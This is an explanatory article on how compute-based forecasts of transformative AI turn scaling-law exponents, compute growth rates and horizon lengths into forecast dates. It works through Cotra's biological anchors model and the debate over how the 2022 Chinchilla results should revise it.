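# Sensitivity of compute-based AI timeline models to a few published scaling exponents

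## How a compute-based forecast turns an exponent into a date

A compute-based forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability by comparing the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation developers can afford for a single training run. The affordable amount grows every year, and the forecast date is the year it reaches the required amount.

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, starting from the number of operations per second in a human brain. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the short history in *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes its own model. The best-known recent version of this approach is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020, which gives a median of about 2050 for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable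 to the industrial revolution. A summary of the report by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI, divides the problem into how much computation transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020 and when somebody could afford that much. The second answer depends on how algorithms improve, how hardware prices fall and how willingness to spend grows.

Nobody has yet trained a model at the scale these forecasts usually concern, so forecasters measure a trend over the observed range and extrapolate it, sometimes across ten or more orders of magnitude. A few numbers, many of them from a small set of published fits, determine the slope of the extrapolated line. Most timeline models use the same short calculation to convert that slope into a calendar year.

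### Compute, loss and power laws

Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains to lay readers that a neural network starts in a random state and learns by trial and error. Millions of times, it makes a guess, receives the right answer and adjusts its internal settings, called parameters. Bigger networks and harder tasks need more trial and error, so training costs more.

The unit of compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule for estimating how many FLOP it takes to train a language model. For each token (a word or piece of a word), training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter, 2 to pass the token through the network and 4 to work out how to adjust the parameters. A network with a trillion parameters that trains on ten trillion tokens therefore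 uses about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

This computation gives the developer a model with a lower loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one tenth would have a loss of 2.3. Some writers prefer perplexity, which is the same measurement on another scale. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent.

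Loss measures how well a model predicts text, and inferring useful ability from it is a separate, less exact step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

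Kaplan and McCandlish's team trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a power law, a relation of the form y = k·x^a. For compute, used as efficiently as possible, their fit was

L = (k/C)^0.050

where C is training compute and k a constant. The number 0.050 is the scaling exponent, and it is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

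This simple form cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring its loss to zero. Later fits add a floor to the loss and apply the power law only to the part above it, called the reducible loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) describes three regimes: a plateau where a model with little data does no better than its best blind guess, a stretch of power-law decline, and a flattening towards the floor. A single exponent describes only the middle stretch, and the fit does not determine where that stretch ends.

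Forecasters plot these quantities on logarithmic axes, where each step multiplies the value by ten. Taking logarithms of y = k·x^a gives log y = log k + a·log x, so a power law becomes a straight line whose slope is the exponent. Growth by a constant factor each year also becomes a straight line if the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis is the calendar. Logarithmic axes are also practical because the compute of frontier language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and on an ordinary axis every model but the last few would lie flat along the bottom. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth rate of training compute in three equivalent units: a factor of 5 a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. The last is the most convenient for forecasting because it is the slope of the line.

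### Effective compute

Developers also learn to do more with the same hardware. To combine both kinds of progress, forecasters multiply physical compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year, and call the product effective compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gave an early estimate. Between 2012 and 2018, the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and image-recognition algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so the paper estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold.

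"Twice as efficient" means reaching the same performance with half the compute, so the efficiency multiplier depends on the performance chosen for the comparison. In discussing regulation, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that effective compute depends on the metric used to define it, such as loss on a test set. The multiplier also depends on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found experimentally that efficiency had improved by a factor of only about 7.9 at the loss a modern network reaches with 10^15 FLOP, far less than earlier work had found for large models. A forecast that uses one multiplier for all scales does not account for this difference.

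### The date formula

Suppose AI of the forecast level needs R units of effective compute, developers have C0 today, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year. After t years they have C0·g^t. Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the wait:

T = log(R/C0) / log(g)

The numerator is the growth still needed and the denominator is the growth rate, both in orders of magnitude if the logarithms are base ten.

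For example, let C0 be 10^27 FLOP, a little more than the Grok 4 run, and let R be 10^33 FLOP, a figure chosen only for illustration. R is then six orders of magnitude above C0. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, or one order of magnitude, the wait is six years. If the forecaster has underestimated R by a factor of ten, the wait grows by only one year, to seven.

The forecast date depends strongly on how fast effective compute grows. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's report, compares an assumed growth rate of 3.6 times a year with a later estimate of 10.7. For the essay's distance of twelve orders of magnitude, the formula gives 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 at the faster. The essay concludes that the choice of R matters little compared with the growth rate. This is right when the candidate values of R are within an order of magnitude or two of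 each other, but too strong in general. The medians of the anchors in Cotra's report run from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, and even at tenfold annual growth, it takes thirteen years to cover those thirteen orders of magnitude.

Real models replace R with a probability distribution and let growth slow as the size of the economy limits spending. When growth slows, there is no single g to divide by, so the forecaster adds up each year's growth in orders of magnitude until the total reaches log(R/C0).

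### Three ways for an exponent to enter

A scaling exponent enters through R. Say a forecaster wants to know how much training data a very large network would need, and has a fit in which data grows as the number of parameters to the power a. Changing a tilts the line, and the further the forecaster follows it, the more the tilt matters. If n is the number of orders of magnitude between the scale where the old and new lines agree and the scale of the forecast, log R changes by the change in a times n, and the date moves by

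ΔT = Δa × n / log10(g)

Raising a from 0.8 to 1.0 over four orders of magnitude adds 0.8 orders of magnitude to the compute requirement. This delays the forecast date by about ten months if available compute grows tenfold a year, or about seventeen months if it grows 3.6-fold a year.

Forecasts that start from a target loss use the reciprocal of the scaling exponent. Zhao and Ren give the compute needed for a reducible loss ε as (A/ε)^(1/α), where A is the fitted coefficient and α the scaling exponent. When α is small, 1/α is large and sensitive to small changes in α. In the 2020 scaling-law paper, for example, a direct fit gave an exponent of 0.050 for compute, and a calculation from the same team's learning curves gave 0.054. The paper describes this as excellent agreement, which it is for predicting loss. But halving the loss takes about 1,050,000 times as much compute with an exponent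 of 0.050, and about 375,000 times as much with 0.054. For a single halving, the gap is 0.45 orders of magnitude, or five months if compute grows tenfold a year.

Changing the growth rate, g, rescales the whole wait. In the six-order example, the wait is 6 years with tenfold annual growth and 8.6 years with fivefold growth. Over twelve orders, both waits double, and so does the gap between them. At a given g, revising a scaling exponent adds or removes a fixed number of years, while revising g rescales the whole wait, including any years the exponent added. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of physical training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. With no algorithmic progress, that range implies a six-order wait of 7.7 to 10 years.

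A growth rate is the factor by which a quantity multiplies each year, so it is not strictly an exponent in a power law. Its logarithm is the slope of the quantity's logarithm plotted against time.

A returns exponent, usually written r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. While people do the research and cumulative effort doubles every two years, efficiency doubles r times every two years, so growth is steady. If AI does the research, r can make g change over time. In the simplest case, the stock of chips is fixed and the research done each year is proportional to current software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before.

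At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. At r = 1.2 each takes 11% less time than the last, and at r = 0.8 each takes 19% more. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 3.1 years at r = 1.2, 5 years at r = 1 and 12.3 years at r = 0.8. When r is above 1, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. At r = 1.2 the formula reaches infinite efficiency after about 4.6 years, so some physical limit has to stop the growth first. The other two kinds of number have no threshold like r = 1, where a small revision can change whether doublings speed up or slow down, as well as the forecast date. The AI Futures Project describes the same condition when it says that a fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last.

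The kinds also leak into one another. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast algorithms improve by fitting a scaling law in which data and parameters become more effective every year. Their formula for the time in which effective data doubles is

(β_data / β_year) × ln 2

where β_data is the scaling exponent for data and β_year is the yearly rate at which better algorithms shrink that part of the loss. The formula for parameters has the same form, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, had derived a similar one for compute. So a measured growth rate already contains a scaling exponent. If somebody revises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 and leaves the yearly improvement alone, the doubling time becomes 20% longer. On a steeper curve, the same improvement in loss is worth less compute.

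Forecasters and their critics call all three kinds of number "exponents" or "trends". Ho's team uses β for both a scaling exponent and a yearly rate, distinguished only by subscript. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the scaling exponent the "return-to-scale exponent", a name very close to the "returns exponent" of the takeoff models. Here "scaling exponent", "growth rate" and "returns exponent" always refer to three different quantities.

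Some published slopes belong to none of the three. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined OpenAI's record of its models' log-perplexity on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. These slopes measure the change in loss over time. If reducible loss falls as C^−α and effective compute C grows by a factor g each year, reducible loss shrinks by a factor of g^α each year, so the slope depends on both the scaling exponent and the growth rate. The curve alone therefore does not show whether a sudden steepening came from a change in the exponent or in the growth rate.

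### Exponent and coefficient change together

The formula for ΔT depends on n, the distance from the scale where the old and new lines agree. A fit to data produces an exponent and a coefficient together, so changing the exponent without adjusting the coefficient usually gives a line that misses the data.

Take a toy law y = x^0.8, with a coefficient of 1, and suppose the data cover x from 10^2 to 10^4. The forecaster needs y at x = 10^10, where the law gives 10^8. A new study then puts the exponent at 1.0. How much does the forecast rise? If y is a compute requirement and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the answers are:

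| Old and new lines agree at | Coefficient of new line | Rise in y at x = 10^10 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 (coefficient unchanged) | 1 | 100 times | 2.0 years |
| x = 10^3 (middle of the data) | 0.25 | 25 times | 1.4 years |
| x = 10^4 (top of the data) | 0.16 | 16 times | 1.2 years |
| x = 10^10 (the forecast itself) | 0.01 | none | none |

The top row puts the new line four times too high at x = 10^3, in the middle of the data, even though changing one input and holding the rest fixed seems like the natural way to test a model. The result also depends on the units. If x is measured in thousands, x = 10^3 becomes x = 1, and holding the new coefficient fixed gives the second row instead of the first. Kaplan, McCandlish and their co-authors warn that the coefficients in their own laws have no fundamental meaning because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is divided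 into tokens. The result of a sensitivity test that holds such a coefficient fixed is therefore arbitrary in the same way.

Only a full refit gives the real answer, and even then the data may not be enough to determine it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) cites fits in which each coefficient varied together with its exponent, partly because the experiments covered a narrow range of model and data sizes. Over a narrow range, a steeper line with a lower starting point is hard to tell apart from a shallower line with a higher one.

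Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much extrapolations differ between power laws that fit the same data about equally well. On synthetic data, they found two power laws that both scored within 1% of the best possible fit. At 300 times the largest training run in the data, the two differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. They then applied the standard fitting procedure to four real sets of training runs from the literature and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one it returned. After an extrapolation of only two and a half orders of magnitude, the compute needed for a target loss varied by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of that spread arises because the procedure stops short of the best fit, and a better search would narrow it. If compute grows tenfold a year, the full spread is equivalent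 to between 1.1 and 2.2 years.

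## 2020 to 2022: the biological anchors model and the Chinchilla revision

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute would be required for an AI more than a thousand times larger than any language model of the time. She extrapolated the amount of data it would need from a relation between data and network size. Two years later, experiments on several hundred language models suggested that the exponent in that relation was about 1.0 instead of about 0.8. How much this changes the forecast depends on how one makes the correction, and forecasters disagreed even about the direction of the change.

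### From the brain to training compute

The calculation starts with the computation the finished AI performs while it runs. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is 10^15 FLOP per second. She multiplies this by ten to allow for how sophisticated the neural networks of 2020 seemed compared with the brain, which gives F = 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A language model processes three or four words in a subjective second, however fast the hardware runs.

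The next quantity is P, the number of parameters. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass, and Cotra assumes that 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second would be enough. Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people speak about 2.5 words a second and read about 4, and human reactions take 100 to 250 milliseconds. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10^16 could have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. Cotra expected developers to aim for fewer parameters, because smaller models need less data, and settled on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second. This makes P about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain and about 1,700 times the 1.75 × 10^11 parameters of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020.

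Training compute then follows from

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

The term K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs. The exponent α determines how fast that number grows with the model's size, and the coefficient K sets its level. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point. This is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts text gets feedback after every token, while one that learns to run a company might wait months for feedback on a decision.

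Cotra works through a small example, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She gives it 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which she prices at $200 million. (The expression printed in her report has 10^11 where the parameter count belongs. That would give 4 × 10^26, so the stated total must come from the correct count.)

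With the same K and α, the transformative model requires 6.5 × 10^14 data points, about two per parameter. Training takes 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP if the horizon is one second, which is close to the bottom of Cotra's range of medians for models of this kind. That range runs from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP, and the higher values all come from longer horizons.

### The six anchors

This formula is only one way to set the compute requirement from biology. Cotra considered six hypotheses, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability. The medians below come from Epoch AI's summary, which puts the long-horizon median at a tenth of the top of Cotra's own range.

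| Anchor | What sets the compute requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | The formula, with H from 1 to 10^3 seconds | 10^32 | 65% for all three neural network anchors |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The formula, with H from 10^3 to 10^6 seconds | 3 × 10^34 | (included above) |
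| Neural network, long horizon | The formula, with H from 10^6 to 10^9 seconds | 10^37 | (included above) |
| Genome | The formula, with one parameter per byte of the human genome and H of several years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The exponent α appears in the three neural network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75% of the weight. It has no effect on the lifetime and evolution anchors. Revising α barely changes the genome anchor, because the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes and researchers had already trained language models with that many parameters. At that size, a new line fitted to the measurements gives almost the same data requirement as the old one. The revision matters for the neural network anchors,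 where the formula extrapolates far beyond the data.

### Where an exponent of 0.8 came from

Part 2 of Cotra's report reviews the theoretical and experimental evidence on how data should grow with model size. The model uses a normal distribution for α, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. This gives α about a one-in-six chance of being above 1.0, and the same chance of being below 0.6.

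Some theoretical results supported the upper part of this range. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an analysis by a researcher at Epoch AI, lists results from statistical learning theory and from simple classes of networks that imply data should grow in direct proportion to parameters (α = 1). It adds that other theoretical analyses disagree, and that researchers dispute how well classical learning theory applies to deep networks.

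The published language-model fit closest to 0.8 is in the 2020 scaling-law paper. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on fixed portions of a web-text dataset and stopped each run when its loss on unseen text no longer improved. They estimated that a network with N parameters needs about 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens to keep a shortage of data from noticeably raising its loss, so a network eight times larger needs roughly five times the data.

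The 0.74 is the ratio of two other scaling exponents, one for how loss falls with parameters (0.076 in a joint fit) and one for how it falls with data (0.103). When the team fitted the two trends separately, the data exponent was 0.095. Dividing 0.076 by 0.095 gives 0.80, so lowering the data exponent by 0.008 raises α by 0.06. Cotra's line still stays close to the published one. At a billion parameters, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 give 2.7 × 10^10 data points, compared with 2.3 × 10^10 from the fit, and even at 3 × 10^14 parameters the two differ only by a factor of 2.5.

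The same paper contains a second, very different exponent for compute-optimal training, the most efficient division of a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data. Kaplan's team found that the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, so data grow as N^0.37. A developer who follows this rule trains a very large network and stops well before its loss levels off. The team notes that the 0.74 rule, which is about avoiding overfitting, does not generally describe the most efficient use of compute.

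Both exponents can be used to estimate how much data a model of a given size needs, and a forecaster in 2020 could have defended either. Extrapolating from GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with an exponent of 0.37 gives about 4.7 × 10^12 tokens for a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly 140 times fewer than on Cotra's line. The choice between two results in one paper therefore changed the compute requirement by about two orders of magnitude, before anyone had revised either result.

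### The Chinchilla experiments

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) returned to the question of how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. They trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways.

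One method used the training curves to find which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Another trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. The third fitted an equation for loss as a function of parameters and data, and calculated the optimum from it. The exponents below describe how fast parameters and data should grow with compute. Dividing the data exponent by the parameter exponent gives the equivalent of Cotra's α.

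| Estimate | Parameters grow as C to the power | Data grow as C to the power | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss along training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best size at fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Fitted loss equation | 0.46 | 0.54 | 1.17 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The Chinchilla result is that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training data, keeping the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters, the training-curve method gives 21.2 trillion tokens.

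DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. According to the new fits, a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters trained with the same compute would have performed better. The team tested this prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on almost every test, including MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, where it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%.

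Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2020 study's result mainly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a network's parameters shrink during training. A network does best if the schedule ends when training does, but the 2020 study used one schedule length for all its models and read off losses partway through. A run interrupted mid-schedule has a higher loss than a run of the same length with a matching schedule, so short runs looked worse than they should have. This matters most for small compute budgets, where the best choice is often a short run. The best model size for a small budget therefore seemed smaller than it really is, and seemed to rise more steeply as budgets grew. The 2020 models were also smaller, many of them below 100 million parameters, and the relation bends slightly as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a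 textbook-style account, likewise attributes the difference to extrapolating from the early part of training.

At the highest compute budgets in the Chinchilla study, the optimal model size grew slightly more slowly than a power law predicts. If this continues, large models will need even more data per parameter than the power law implies. This is a concern in its own right for a forecast at 3 × 10^14 parameters, which is more than four orders of magnitude beyond the largest models in the fits, at 16 billion parameters. The team had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla.

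### Ten times the compute, or eight hundred

Within days, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022) linked to the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and wondered whether it had implications for Cotra's biological anchors model. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the number of data points now appeared to grow in proportion to parameters, instead of to parameters to the power 0.8. He calculated that a transformative model 100,000 times larger than current ones would therefore need 10 times as much compute as Cotra had estimated. Hilton put the delay at "on the order of a few years", to the extent that one trusts the neural network anchors.

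The factor of 10 is 100,000^0.2, but the same change of exponent in Cotra's formula gives a much larger factor. If K stays at 1,700 and P is 3 × 10^14, raising α from 0.8 to 1.0 multiplies the data by (3 × 10^14)^0.2, which is 786.

As with the toy law earlier, the answer depends on where the old and new lines meet. Hilton's calculation implicitly places that point at the size of current models, five orders of magnitude below the forecast model size, while holding K fixed places it at one parameter, fourteen and a half orders below. The fixed-K line requires 1,700 data points per parameter at every size, about 80 times the Chinchilla result of 21.

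With the measured level, the old line, 1,700·P^0.8, and the new one, 21·P, cross at about 3.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters is about 86,000 times that size, so its data requirement rises from 6.5 × 10^14 to 6.3 × 10^15, a factor of 9.7. Hilton's round figure of 100,000 was therefore close to the size ratio, although a model with 3.5 billion parameters was small by 2022. If the lines had crossed at GPT-3's size instead, the factor would have been 4.4.

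Converting these factors into years requires a growth rate for effective compute. For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, computation prices would halve every two and a half years, and spending would double every two years. Under these assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year until spending reaches its ceiling. The table also uses the assumed 3.6-fold annual growth and the later estimate of roughly tenfold annual growth from *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

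| Old and new lines agree at | Rise in compute requirement | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth | Delay at tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One parameter (K fixed at 1,700) | 786 times | 7.4 years | 5.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 3.5 billion parameters (measured level) | 9.7 times | 2.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.0 year |
| 175 billion parameters (GPT-3) | 4.4 times | 1.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |

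Hilton's "few years" fits Cotra's own slow growth assumptions. At the faster growth that developers actually achieved, the same revision costs about one year.

These shifts are for a single set of constants, whereas the full model uses distributions. Rerunning a copy of the neural network anchor with the Chinchilla data level and α centred on 1.0 (standard deviation 0.1) raises the median requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, well above Hilton's figure of one. Most of that increase comes from the data level. The copy originally had a median of 10^11.2 data points for a trillion-parameter model, and the Chinchilla figure of 21.2 trillion is 2.1 orders of magnitude higher. Extending the line from a trillion parameters to 3 × 10^14 with the steeper exponent adds only 0.5. Attributing the whole increase to the change in α from 0.8 to 1.0 therefore overstates the exponent's effect about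 fivefold.

The correction also grows with model size. The data requirement rises about fivefold at 10^13 parameters, the bottom of Cotra's range, and about thirtyfold at 10^17. The revision therefore delays the late tail of the forecast more than the early dates.

The Chinchilla paper's methods give different token counts when extrapolated to 3 × 10^14 parameters. For Gopher's budget, the fitted loss equation recommends 40 billion parameters, which implies 2.4 trillion tokens, or 60 per parameter. Extrapolating from there with the equation's α of 1.17 gives about 8.5 × 10^16 tokens, 13 times the figure from the training-curve method. The paper reasonably describes its three methods as giving comparable predictions, since its advice was for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. For Cotra's purpose, the choice of method mattered more than the revision of α from 0.8 to 1.0.

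### Longer in the model, shorter in the world

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the AI Futures Project, replied to Hilton that the discovery should shorten timelines overall, because developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute. nostalgebraist agreed that actual timelines should shorten, unless finding enough data became a practical problem, but pointed out that Cotra's model would still predict longer timelines than before.

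This happens because the model fixes the parameter count, P, in advance. It infers P from the computation a brain performs, then estimates when somebody can afford to train a network of that size. If researchers find that networks of every size benefit from more data, training this particular network costs more. The network would also be more capable, but the formula doesn't include capability. nostalgebraist called this a "weird thing about Bio Anchors": the forecast depends on when somebody can train a model that uses enough compute to run, and improvements in models that use less compute don't change it.

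A simple argument supports Kokotajlo's position. After Chinchilla, a developer could still train 3 × 10^14 parameters on Cotra's original 6.5 × 10^14 data points, using the same compute and getting the same result. Finding a better recipe therefore cannot raise the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability. To conclude that the revision delays the real date, one would have to believe that the original recipe would never have produced transformative AI and that the Chinchilla experiments revealed this. That reading is possible, since the experiments showed that large models trained on few tokens per parameter perform worse than their size allows, but it makes the number of parameters an odd thing to hold constant.

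Kokotajlo suggested lowering the estimate of P instead, and Gopher and Chinchilla offer a rough guide to how much. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and performed better. The comparison is plausible because Gopher had trained on about one token per parameter, and Cotra's hypothetical model has about two data points per parameter. If the transformative model can also shrink fourfold, to 7.5 × 10^13 parameters, and F shrinks in proportion, it needs 3.9 × 10^30 FLOP at 21 data points per parameter and a one-second horizon. Cotra's original constants gave 6.5 × 10^30. The requirement therefore falls by about 40% instead of rising tenfold, and at 3.6-fold annual growth the date moves about five months earlier instead of nearly two years later. This estimate relies on a single pair of models, thousands of times smaller than the one in the forecast, but it shows that a fourfold reduction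 in P and F is enough to reverse the direction of the revision.

Hilton accepted that the effect Kokotajlo described was real but disputed its size. It would cancel a delay of several years only if Chinchilla amounted to several years more progress than expected, and he thought it came nowhere near that. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's perplexity was 7.16 and Gopher's was 7.75, so Chinchilla's loss was about 4% lower. With the 2020 exponent of 0.050 for compute, a 4% fall in loss corresponds to a little over twice the compute, or about seven months of progress if compute grows 3.6-fold a year. This estimate is crude, and Hoffmann's team warns that Chinchilla's larger training set may have included some of the test text, but it supports Hilton's view of the size of the gain.

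The MMLU result supports Kokotajlo somewhat more. A group of 73 forecasters had predicted a best score of 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022. Some of this lead predates the new training recipe, because Gopher had already beaten the group's prediction for June 2022.

The disagreement is partly about how strongly the brain's size should count as evidence about the size of a transformative model. Someone who considers it strong evidence should accept at least some of the delay. One reason to doubt it is that evolution may have favored larger brains over longer childhoods, because a long childhood raises the risk of dying before having children. In that case, human brains are large for the amount of experience they receive, and an AI that trains on more data could match them with fewer parameters. Brains may also learn better than artificial networks, which would raise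 the estimate again.

nostalgebraist later added a point that reduces the stakes for both sides. Cotra's distribution over α was broad and already gave real weight to 1.0 and above, so the news was less relevant than he had first thought. A forecaster with that distribution had partly priced in the revision. What it should have changed is the width of the distribution as much as its centre.

### The exponent and the horizon length

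If the line passes through the Chinchilla data, changing α by 0.2 changes the compute requirement at 3 × 10^14 parameters by about one order of magnitude. The horizon length, H, varies over nine orders of magnitude across Cotra's three neural network anchors. Because H multiplies the requirement directly, moving from one end of that range to the other shifts the date by 16 years if compute grows 3.6-fold a year, or 9 years if it grows tenfold. These figures support Cotra's view that H was her biggest source of uncertainty.

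Cotra's case for long horizons starts from how slowly artificial networks learn. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly any job. She argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Training would have to select for that ability, as evolution did over generations that lasted months or years. Determining which of two models learns better may require a similarly long stretch of experience.

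She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be short. People can reward a model immediately for behaviour that they expect to bring benefits later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Long plans may break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn one at a time. And even when a task has a long horizon, most of the learning can still be fast. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 reached a very high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, in games that last about twenty minutes. It did so largely because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre long-range strategy.

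No published fit supplied a value for H, so there was no fitted value to revise as Chinchilla revised α. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) later tried to measure both quantities outside language. For *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, they trained networks of many sizes on simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions, and its score need not improve smoothly with compute. In a shooting game, for example, a little skill at aiming may double the score, while further progress barely changes it. They therefore measured a model's performance by the least compute that any model in the same family needed to reach the same score.

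The optimal number of parameters grew as compute to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8, which corresponds to an α between 1.5 and 0.25 in Cotra's terms. The paper says that biological anchors are "particularly sensitive" to this exponent because the extrapolation is so long, but that its own measured values should not be taken literally. The runs did not have separate learning-rate schedules for each compute budget, the same flaw that had distorted the results of the 2020 language study. The paper says that careful measurement might give an exponent of 0.5 everywhere, and so an α of 1, but that its evidence is inconclusive.

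The coefficients varied much more than measurement error could explain. For models of the same size, efficient training on Dota 2 took about 2,000 times longer than on the digit task, although the exponents were similar. In a forecast, a gap like that has the same effect as a change in H. It amounts to 3.3 orders of magnitude, several times the effect of the Chinchilla revision.

Hilton and colleagues also used the digit task to test the effect of the horizon directly. Each label earned an immediate reward, but they altered the learning algorithm to spread the credit for each reward over earlier, irrelevant actions. By changing how far back the credit reached, they varied the horizon h from 1 to 256 steps. The number of examples a network needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a constant plus a term proportional to h. The exponent hardly changed once they allowed for larger models that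 had not trained for long enough.

A task with a thousand times the horizon therefore need not require a thousand times the data. If the fixed part is as large as the cost of 1,000 steps of horizon, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 1,000 only doubles the total. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum discussion of the paper, concludes that compute requirements are lower than simple multiplication would suggest, but notes that the experiment left out sparse rewards, which could raise the requirements again. The digits were also independent of one another, so the model never had to explore or plan, which are the main reasons to expect long-horizon tasks to be hard.

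The exponent could still matter as much as the horizon. A commenter on *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* estimated by mental arithmetic that if α could be anywhere between 0.3 and 1.6, roughly the range found in published experiments across different domains, the compute requirement would be uncertain by about 15 orders of magnitude, more than the whole range of H. That calculation assumes that the scaling lines for different values of α meet at a model with one parameter. If they meet at 3.5 billion parameters instead, the spread is about 6.4 orders of magnitude, which is still large. The analysis's author replied that many of the published exponents were probably wrong and put more than 50% on α being 1. The author considered the horizon the harder problem, since even a well-resourced laboratory would struggle to measure it, and leaned towards short horizons because developers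 had often turned long tasks into short ones. Language models, for example, do most of their learning one token at a time.

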